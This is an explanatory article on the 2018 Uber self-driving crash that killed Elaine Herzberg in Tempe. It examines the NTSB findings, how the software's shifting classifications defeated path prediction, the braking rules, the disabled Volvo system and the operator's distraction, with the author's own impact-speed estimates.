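# Uber's 2018 self-driving fatality and the difficulty of anticipating edge cases in automated systems

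## The 2018 crash in Tempe and what an edge case is

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the computer went wrong. Herzberg's was the first recorded death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car.

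The crash also illustrates a general engineering problem. Developers must decide in advance which situations an automated system should handle, but the system eventually encounters others. Engineers call these edge cases, although they disagree on exactly what the term covers. Whether Herzberg's crossing was one, and in what sense, depends partly on what happened that night and partly on how self-driving cars work.

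### The crash and its official cause

Most of the facts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors, computers and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about the 45 mph speed limit, on a dry road under street lights.

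Herzberg was walking east from the landscaped median, with the bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her until the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had begun to slow, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. Herzberg died at the scene. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact, was unhurt.

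The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also identified three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, which is the tendency of people to monitor an automated system poorly, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that govern how an organization handles risk. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired (her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine) and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

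That statement doesn't mention the software's failure to recognize Herzberg, which the NTSB lists among its separate findings as a limitation whose risk Uber "did not adequately manage". The reasoning is that the system was still under development, so Uber should have expected it to make mistakes, and the safety of testing it on public roads depended on what was in place to catch them. That seems a sensible way to judge a test program, but it puts less emphasis on the software's mistake, and the wording of the probable cause doesn't mean that the software worked.

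The NTSB determines probable cause, but it does not assign fault or legal liability. It gathers facts and recommends safety measures, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported.

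### The parts of an automated driving system

Newsday described the Volvo as "fully autonomous", which was Uber's aim but overstated what the car could do. The NTSB's term is a developmental automated driving system. Within set limits, the sensors and software of an automated driving system perform the whole driving task, including changing lanes, overtaking, turning and stopping at traffic lights. Driver assistance, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, helps with part of the driving but leaves a person in charge. Uber intended its system to do all the driving on its chosen routes, but kept an operator in the seat because the system could not yet do so reliably.

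Engineers have traditionally built these systems as a chain of stages, each passing its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) divides the chain into perception, prediction, planning and control. Splitting perception in two and separating braking from the other controls makes the Tempe crash easier to follow.

1. Sensing. The Uber car carried one lidar on its roof, a device that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light, with a range of over 100 meters. It also had eight radars, which do the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras. Together they covered the full circle around the car.
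2. Classification. The software combines the readings into distinct objects and gives each one a label. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for anything it could not identify.
3. Prediction. The software estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Uber's version relied on the object's tracking history, meaning its stored past positions, and on a "goal", meaning the movement that the software assumed for an object with that label in that place. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to carry on along the lane.
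4. Planning. The software chooses a path and speed for the car itself. Uber's plan began as a route that the company had mapped in advance, and the software revised it whenever the predicted path of some object crossed the car's own.
5. Braking, along with steering and throttle. The last stage turns the plan into commands to the machinery.

This arrangement lets engineers examine and replace one stage without rebuilding the rest, but it also lets errors pass from one stage to the next. A wrong label can lead to a wrong goal, which produces a wrong predicted path. If that path leads safely past the car, the planner has no reason to slow down. This can happen without any component failing, and the Uber system reported no sensor or system failure during the crash trip.

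Problems also arise where one stage passes its output to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Many developers have responded with "end-to-end" systems, which train the stages together toward the final driving behavior. The 2018 Uber software, as the NTSB describes it, used the older design of separate stages.

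### Where the system should work, and what it has learned

Developers design a driving system for a limited set of roads, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives as examples restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

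Uber's domain in Tempe was limited to routes the company had already mapped, and operators could not switch the system on anywhere else. The company capped the speed at 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain, falling snow, and snow on the road. It allowed testing in any lighting, by day or night.

North Mill Avenue at 9:58 that evening met all of those conditions, so the crash happened inside the domain, in circumstances that Uber had declared suitable for testing. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that new situations and edge cases can occur even within a well-specified domain. A domain sets outer limits without listing everything that can happen within them, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. The restrictions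 that the NTSB records for Tempe cover roads, speed and weather, but not how people on those roads might behave.

A self-driving car also has a second, unwritten boundary, set by its training data. Much of the car's software comes from machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from a large collection of examples, the training data. An input unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines the term more exactly as an input that does not come from the same statistical distribution as the training data. Neural networks tend to do well on data from the distribution they learned and worse on data from outside it. If engineers collect driving data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution because it changes the camera images and the way the car responds to its controls.

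The two boundaries can differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign on a road inside the operational design domain. The car ought to obey the sign, but the model may never learn it because it appears in so few training images. Tuning the training for the best overall score can leave the same gap, since one unlearned sign barely lowers the score. A developer can therefore declare in good faith that a car works under certain conditions, even though its training included very few examples of some things found in those conditions.

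### Two meanings of "edge case"

In engineering generally, an edge case is a problem that arises at an extreme, such as when a quantity is at its maximum or minimum, or at the boundary where one behavior gives way to another. A program that averages a list of numbers may work on ten entries or ten thousand but crash on an empty list because it tries to divide by zero. The standards body BSI uses the term in a fairly close sense for automated vehicles. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines it as a "rare but plausible" value of a single parameter, and a "corner case" as a combination of several such values. In January 2020 the entry described a whole scenario with extreme or rare conditions, but by June BSI had narrowed it to the single value.

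The Tempe crash barely qualifies as an edge case in this first sense. The car's speed was the closest thing to an extreme value, since it was at Uber's 45 mph cap, but the NTSB does not connect it to the software's failure to recognize Herzberg.

The other sense comes from people who work on self-driving cars, especially Philip Koopman, an engineer who has spent about 30 years on their safety. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything that the training data leaves out or under-represents. This includes rare objects and events, but also common things that happened to be absent where the data was collected, such as high-visibility vests when the training routes avoided construction zones. Bright yellow clothing is common, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people wearing it, apparently because the system had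 never trained in rain or near roadworks.

Koopman explains the idea with a simplified two-dimensional chart on which each dot is one piece of training data about driving conditions. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and the developer presumes that the car will cope with any new situation that falls inside a cluster. Point A, between the clusters, might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. The system has no category for damp, so it may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B, far outside both clusters, might be a frozen road or a flood, and the system has no nearby data to extrapolate from. A real car's data has many more than two dimensions, which leaves much more room between the clusters and around them.

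Gaps of this sort can occur even when every object in a scene is familiar, because the correct behavior can depend on how the objects relate to one another. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole and it isn't fixed in the ground, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow".

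Herzberg's crossing looks like a case of this kind. A person, a bicycle and a city street at night are all ordinary. The combination was a person walking a bicycle across the lanes where there was no crosswalk. In the picture, that is closer to point A than to point B, since someone walking a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. The comparison is loose, however. The software's labels for Herzberg included "vehicle" and "other" as well as "bicycle", so it was not simply switching between pedestrian and cyclist, and the NTSB does not describe what the training data contained.

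The NTSB does establish that the design had a gap. Uber's software could label someone a pedestrian, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. More training images would not have added that goal. An older definition by Koopman and co-authors, which Rahmani and colleagues quote, covers such gaps by including rare situations that will trouble a large fleet but "have not been captured in the design or requirements process". If the two definitions are combined, an edge case is a situation that a system's design or training data leaves out or under-represents, whether or not it is rare in the world, and Herzberg's crossing was an edge case in that sense.

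Koopman accepts that under a definition this broad, every mistake a self-driving car makes is an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it. Calling a crash an edge case therefore doesn't explain it. Under the older definition, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers identify it and provide for it, so the term describes the state of the system at a particular time. Koopman complains that companies use the term as an excuse after an embarrassing incident, to suggest that the event was too unusual to worry about.

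Whether somebody should have dealt with the situation beforehand is, as he says, a legitimate concern, but it has no bearing on whether the situation counts as an edge case. So the label leaves open the main question about Tempe, which is whether Uber could have foreseen the situation. Perhaps nobody could reasonably have been expected to anticipate a woman walking a bicycle across a lit road. Or people at Uber may have known quite well that pedestrians cross in the middle of the block, and sent the car out with no provision for it.

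## How the car detected the pedestrian but mispredicted her path

Published accounts disagree about what went wrong in the software, and whether anyone could have foreseen the crash depends partly on the answer. The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead, but for the next four seconds the software did not predict a path that would bring her in front of the car.

### From sensor readings to a predicted path

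The car's radar, lidar and cameras had different ranges. Each radar could detect objects up to 180 meters away in its long-range mode, which had a 20-degree field of view, and up to 65 meters away in its wider mode, which had a 90-degree field of view. The lidar's range was about 100 meters, and the cameras' range depended on the object's size and on visibility. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg at 350 feet (107 meters) and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 99 meters, which is consistent with these ranges.

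The cameras seem to have contributed little, although the NTSB does not say so. In its timeline, every label after the first came from the lidar, and Herzberg becomes visible in the driving system's forward-camera recording only about 2 seconds before impact.

The software combined the sensor readings, a step called fusion, using a priority scheme that favored tracking by some sensors over others and newer detections over older ones. It then calculated a heading and speed for each object and classified it.

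The classification mattered mainly because it led to a goal. Uber's engineers had described the idea in a patent application filed in August 2017, seven months before the crash. *Machine Learning for Predicting Locations of Objects Perceived by Autonomous Vehicles* (Haynes, Dewancker and colleagues, 2019) describes a goal as representing the decisions that would take an object to some destination, such as turning left, turning right or stopping at a stop sign. The prediction software lists candidate goals for each object, scores them for likelihood, and works out a trajectory for each of the best ones. The candidates can depend on the type of object. Vehicles get the usual routes along traffic lanes, bicycles get bike lanes and paths, and pedestrians get the places where they usually walk, for which the example given is "along a crosswalk".

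The patent application lists possible designs, so it doesn't establish what was running in the Tempe car. But the NTSB's shorter description of the crash software matches its basic approach. The software combined an object's goal and tracking history to generate several possible paths, and updated them whenever the sensors produced a new position.

The software guessed an object's goal from what objects of that type usually do, and used the object's earlier positions as evidence about that particular object. When the classification changed, the software stopped using those positions, which left it with only the current position and whatever goal went with the new label.

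The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". The NTSB explains in a footnote that these objects were unknown, so their general direction of travel was too. The software treated them as static, fixed where the sensors had just detected them, and disregarded them as obstacles unless that spot was directly in the car's path. Some default is unavoidable, and standing still is a decent guess for a trash can or debris. But "static" is still a definite prediction, and predicting that an object just outside the car's lane will stay there gives the car no reason to slow down.

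Haynes and colleagues had described other ways of handling an object that fits no goal. Their system would first project the object's current position, heading and speed forward in time, a method they recommend for cases including "unconventional behavior". If a further check rejected that projection, the system could assume that the object would stay put, or it could plan the car's route to avoid the whole area. Uber's engineers had written down a more cautious default than the one the NTSB describes in the crash car.

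### The timeline from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

Uber played back the sensor and vehicle data from the trip at the investigators' request, and the NTSB used the output to reconstruct what the software did. The table below condenses the NTSB's timeline. Each entry holds until the next one. The "left lane" is the left through lane, next to the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Tracking history | Predicted path |
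|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None: first detection | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None: treated as a new object | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | None: label changed | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Available | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Lost at each change | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
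| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | None: label changed | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Available | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | None: label changed | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | None: label changed | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

The software alternated between two wrong predictions about Herzberg, who was walking east across the road. When its label for her had just changed, or was "other", it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for some tracking history to build up, it predicted that she would follow the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would, and so move north alongside the car.

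By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software had just changed her label back to "other", so it predicted that she would stay there and planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car toward the side she was heading for. After another 0.3 seconds, the maneuver was no longer possible.

The software did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It did so because it detected what it labeled a bicycle in the car's lane, not because it predicted that she would cross. It treated the situation as an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay on braking called action suppression.

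According to the NTSB, the system could immediately assign a newly labeled bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, even with no history. It did roughly that at 1.2 seconds before impact, but it is hard to explain why the same new label produced a static path at 2.6 seconds. The NTSB notes only that prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those in its table.

### Three faults that accounts run together

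In November 2019, before its final report, the board released several hundred pages of supporting documents. One passage in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* drew particular attention: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross a road where they are not supposed to. Fortune (2019) quoted it. The journalist Mark Harris went further in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, writing that the software could classify something as a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk. An account in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of harm involving AI, also blames the missing crosswalk for the software's failure to recognize her.

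Most of the evidence suggests that the software could classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. Both NTSB documents explain how it handled people it had already labeled as pedestrians in such places, and the final report's analysis states that it could detect and identify pedestrians. The idea that it could not comes from the NTSB's own statement that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" at a place without a crosswalk.

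There were really three faults, at different points in the chain, and they would have needed different repairs.

**The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.** The NTSB has the least to say about this failure of perception, noting only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have made identifying her harder. She was pushing it on her left side, away from the approaching car, so parts of its outline would have shown in front of her and behind her. This explanation is a guess from the geometry and does not come from the NTSB.

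**Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history.** In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that if the software keeps relabeling an object and restarting its trajectory from zero, it never has a reliable trajectory. It therefore cannot apply the simplest rule, which is to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it is.

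The design has some logic, because when a label changes, the new detection may have come from a different object, and joining the positions of two objects would produce a path that neither took. The NTSB does not report whether that was Uber's reason. In this case, the changes in Herzberg's label made the system discard good information about where she had been.

The lost history cannot fully explain the wrong prediction, however. The software labeled her a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had about a second of history in which she was walking across the lane. It still predicted that she would travel along the lane. It seems to have given the goal more weight than her observed movement, although the NTSB does not explain how it balanced the two. Her label also stayed the same from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, when she was classified as "other", but the software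 kept treating her as static because that was its rule for unknown objects.

**The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.** The quoted passage describes this fault, but it may have made no difference that night because the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian.

According to the NTSB, the software might have predicted a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity, even without a crossing goal, if it had detected the person as a pedestrian and kept that label from one reading to the next. Adding only the crossing goal would not have changed any entry in the timeline.

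The lack of a crossing goal was still a serious gap, because velocity helps predict a pedestrian's path only once the person is moving. If a pedestrian is standing at the curb, waiting for a break in traffic, the tracking history shows a stationary object. The software then needs some other reason, such as a crossing goal, to expect that the person might step out.

### What a straight line would have predicted

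A rough calculation, not made by the NTSB, indicates how much information Herzberg's earlier positions contained. It uses only the road's dimensions and two of the positions that investigators recovered from Uber's data.

North Mill Avenue is 51 feet wide at the crash site, measured from the median curb to the far side. A 4-foot bicycle lane and two through lanes of 13.6 feet each take up 31.2 feet of that, which leaves 19.8 feet for the left-turn lanes beside the median. Measured from the median curb, the left through lane therefore runs from about 20 to 33 feet, and the car's lane from about 33 to 47 feet. (This ignores the width of the painted lines.)

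The NTSB puts Herzberg about 10 feet from the median curb at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, so she was about 19.8 feet across. She had covered 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds, which is nearly 5.8 feet per second, or just under 4 mph. That is a brisk walk. If she kept going in a straight line at the same pace, her position at the time of impact would be

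19.8 + (5.8 × 3.9) ≈ 42 feet,

which is well inside the car's lane.

The actual time of impact was not available to the software, but it could have estimated when the car would reach Herzberg's path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and moving at 44.8 mph, so without slowing it would have arrived in about 3.7 seconds. Herzberg would then have been about 41 feet across the road, nearly the same position as the one calculated from the actual time of impact.

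The line also fits what happened afterwards fairly well. It puts her at the edge of the car's lane at about 1.5 seconds, which is when the software's record first places her partly in the car's path. It puts her slightly right of the lane's center at impact, and the damage to the front of the Volvo was slightly toward the passenger side.

Extending a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions would have been enough to predict a collision nearly four seconds ahead. This calculation works for any moving object, so it didn't require the system to recognize her as a person or label her at all.

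Predicting her path may still have been hard. A line drawn through two approximate positions is unreliable, since moving the second position by one foot shifts the result by more than three feet. The calculation also assumes that all these detections came from one object. Investigators knew this in hindsight, but the software had to work it out as it went along.

People don't always continue in a straight line. Someone who steps off a median may well stop at the next lane marking to let a car go by. A car that braked hard for everyone whose current course crossed its own would often brake unnecessarily, which can be dangerous when there is traffic behind it. Slowing down and continuing to watch would have been a reasonable response to such an uncertain forecast, but the software had no basis even for that, because none of its predictions had the pedestrian entering the lane.

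### Uber's changes and its replay of the crash

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with different prediction software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and used those positions as well as the object's goal to predict its path. It could also assign crossing midblock as a possible goal for a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk. These two changes address the second and third faults. Uber also changed how the system fused its sensor readings, but the NTSB doesn't describe that change in detail. It also doesn't specify what the new software would predict for a moving object that stayed classified as "other" the whole time.

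When investigators asked whether later changes to the software would have made a difference, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 meters (290 feet) away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the street on a collision course with the car, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to the final report, that would have prevented the crash.

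The result is somewhat encouraging, but Uber ran the replay itself, about six months after the crash. By then its engineers knew where Herzberg had been, how the old software had classified her, and which rules had let it drop her from its predictions. Software that a company has revised after a fatal failure ought to pass a replay of that failure, so passing is very weak evidence of how well it would handle a situation that nobody at Uber had yet seen.

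The replay also can't show which change produced the improvement. The September version changed more than prediction, and it labeled Herzberg correctly so early that the run barely tested how the software would handle changing labels. Better classification may account for most of the improvement, and it is the change that the NTSB explains least. Running the new software with the old, unstable labels would have been a more informative test of whether it could still predict the crossing, but the NTSB does not mention any such test.

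Uber's researchers were also working on predictors that took more account of uncertainty. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that turns each road user's surroundings into an image and feeds it to a neural network, which produces several possible trajectories with a probability for each. Uber tested the method on recorded data and on a closed course, then installed it in a fleet of its cars. *Discrete Residual Flow for Probabilistic Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2019), also from Uber's self-driving group, describes a similar method for pedestrians, which assigns probabilities to the positions a person might occupy and updates them for each successive future moment.

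The software in the Uber car also generated multiple possible paths, but assigning a probability to each one makes the prediction more useful. When someone is at the edge of a lane, the model can assign some probability to the person waiting and some to the person walking on, so the planner can slow the car even when a crossing is only possible. A predictor built for pedestrians still needs to have objects identified as pedestrians as input, and in a car with separate stages, the classifier does this.

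## Why neither the brakes nor the operator stopped the car

After the software failed to predict Herzberg's path, its emergency braking, Volvo's separate emergency braking system, or the operator could still have prevented the collision or made it less severe. But Uber had restricted its software's emergency braking, switched off Volvo's system, and cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one, all of which left more of the work to a single operator.

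### Uber's rules for emergencies

The software normally changed the car's speed and direction gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency when preventing a collision would require exceeding either of two limits. The first was a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration increases, to 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s².

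The car could brake much harder than that. Tempe police calculated from the car's capabilities and the road's friction that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g at the crash site.

According to the NTSB, the software followed these steps in an emergency:

1. It withheld braking for the one second of action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert her that the delay had begun.
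2. If the hazard was still there and the operator hadn't taken over, the software worked out whether braking within the two limits would prevent a collision.
3. If it would, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If it wouldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften an impact that it could not prevent.

In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before. The alert then sounded, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and moving at 40.5 mph. The NTSB couldn't tell whether the gradual slowdown had started by the time the operator turned the wheel.

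The NTSB doesn't discuss an odd consequence of these rules. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed. The car got closer during the one-second delay, so the braking required for an obstacle that stayed in its path could only increase. Step 3 could therefore apply only if something changed during the delay, such as a pedestrian walking most of the way out of the lane. If the obstacle stayed in the car's path, the software alerted the operator and slowed the car gently, but the operator then had one second less to act.

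Uber's reason for the delay was false alarms. It told investigators that the software might detect hazards that didn't exist and make extreme maneuvers for no reason. That was a fair concern, since hard braking can hurt people inside the car as well as prevent collisions with people outside it. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports injuries from hard braking among test drivers at two other developers. Traffic behind is a danger too. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed sudden braking.)

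The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". It objects more to combining this delay with a decision not to brake hard afterwards. By then, a false alarm was still possible but was a much weaker reason not to brake hard, because the software had spent a full second checking the hazard and still calculated that the car would hit something.

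### What immediate braking would have achieved

The NTSB does not estimate how fast the car would have been going at impact if it had braked as soon as the software detected the emergency, but the speeds it reports allow a rough calculation. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second) and was about 73 feet (22.3 meters) from the point of impact.

Suppose the software had started braking immediately under its existing jerk limit. The deceleration after *t* seconds would be 5*t*, so the speed lost by then would be half of 5*t*². After 1.2 seconds, the car's speed would be

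19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 15.7 meters per second,

which is about 35 mph. The car would have reached Herzberg a few hundredths of a second later than it did, at nearly that speed. This assumes that braking started from zero. In fact the car was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for its planned right turn, and if the emergency braking had been added to that, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

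After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that rate, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, by which time the car would have slowed to 18.1 meters per second and covered 6.6 meters. It would have had 15.7 meters left in which to brake at the maximum, so its speed at impact would have been

√(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) ≈ 10.4 meters per second,

or about 23 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
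|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing (what happened) | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Old jerk limit, starting from zero | About 35 mph |
| Old jerk limit, added to the planned slowing | About 30 mph |
| Later jerk limit, same 7 m/s² maximum | About 23 mph |
| An immediate 0.92 g | Car stops about 5 feet short |

The last row is optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to build up force and the car was covering more than 6 feet every tenth of a second. The car might still have hit her, though probably at low speed. But the NTSB's description of the collision as beyond the system's braking specifications doesn't mean it was beyond the car's brakes. Stopping in 73 feet required an average deceleration of about 0.85 g, which is more than Uber allowed but less than the car could achieve.

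Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision on its own. With the other rules unchanged, the software still would not have braked hard, because it could not have avoided the crash within its limits. Even if Uber had also allowed braking to soften a crash, the old jerk limit would have kept the impact at 30 mph or more. The higher jerk limit would have made much more difference by reducing the impact speed to 23 mph, at which a car has only about a third of the energy it has at 39 mph. The car would also have reached the pedestrian about a quarter of a second later, but she would have walked only about another foot and a half in that time, probably too little to get clear.

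The limits also meant that the software had to predict a collision early. By a similar estimate, a car going 44 or 45 mph needed nearly 140 feet, or about 2.2 seconds of travel at that speed, to stop within them. The software had been tracking Herzberg for more than three seconds before the car came that close, so a correct prediction would have let it stop the car without invoking the emergency rules.

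Uber later shortened action suppression, then removed it, and let the software brake hard even when braking would only make a crash less severe. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times as much room to brake as one at 25 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to start braking while the hazard is much farther away and harder to judge. The Pittsburgh result is reassuring for slow streets, but it doesn't show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily in Tempe.

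### Volvo's automatic emergency braking

The Volvo was built with a system called City Safety, which could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals ahead. It warned the driver of an imminent collision, then braked by itself if the driver didn't respond. Both functions worked whenever a person was driving the car, but switched off automatically when Uber's software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two systems were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the car's brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands at once.

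Accounts of the crash often confuse the disabling of Volvo's system with the restrictions on Uber's own braking. For example, Connecticut Public's *NTSB*, a May 2018 news story about the board's preliminary findings, says the software failed to brake because Uber had disabled Volvo's system, then quotes Uber's wish to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That was the reason for restricting Uber's emergency braking, whereas Volvo's system was off because of the radar and brake conflicts.

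The preliminary findings were somewhat misleading. They included Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, whereas the final report describes software that could brake at up to 0.71 g in an emergency if that would prevent the collision. They also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but it did sound an alert, though only after the one-second delay, when it was too late to help. The distinction matters because the braking and alert systems each needed their own repair.

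Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. It used the car's known position and speed, and varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of the approach. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

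In the versions where the car missed her, it arrived late enough for her to walk out of its way. The result therefore depends on how she moved, and Volvo assumed a straight path and a constant pace in every version. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is a large assumption because Uber's software had failed to detect and recognize a person with a bicycle at night.

Volvo rated the pedestrian and cyclist detection for speeds up to 43 mph. The Uber car was slightly above that limit, traveling at over 44 mph when the simulated warning sounded and between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on. The NTSB doesn't explain how the simulation handled the limit.

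Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had also found that a Volvo sedan with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded cautiously that City Safety "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the Tempe crash. That seems about right, since even a 28 mph reduction in speed, the most that City Safety could achieve for a pedestrian, would have made the collision much less severe.

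When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, City Safety stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. So the conflicts could be solved, at least with nine months and a strong reason to do it. Uber might reasonably have judged in 2017 that this wasn't worth the engineering time if its own software could prevent collisions, but the NTSB found that in some respects the software was worse at this than the system it replaced.

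### What the operator was doing

Uber instructed operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet in the center of the dashboard.

A camera inside the car recorded where Rafaela Vasquez was looking. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She started to steer left 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

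Accounts conflict over what Vasquez was looking at. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it in the last 19 minutes before the crash. The camera had recorded her putting a phone in the bottom of the console before the trip. Her personal account with a video service had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road.

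The operator's lawyers later gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her right knee. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the video could not directly show what was on any screen there. If the lawyers were right, part of the distraction came from Uber's software, which would increase the company's share of the blame. But she still wasn't watching the road, and this account contradicts what she had told investigators about where the phones were.

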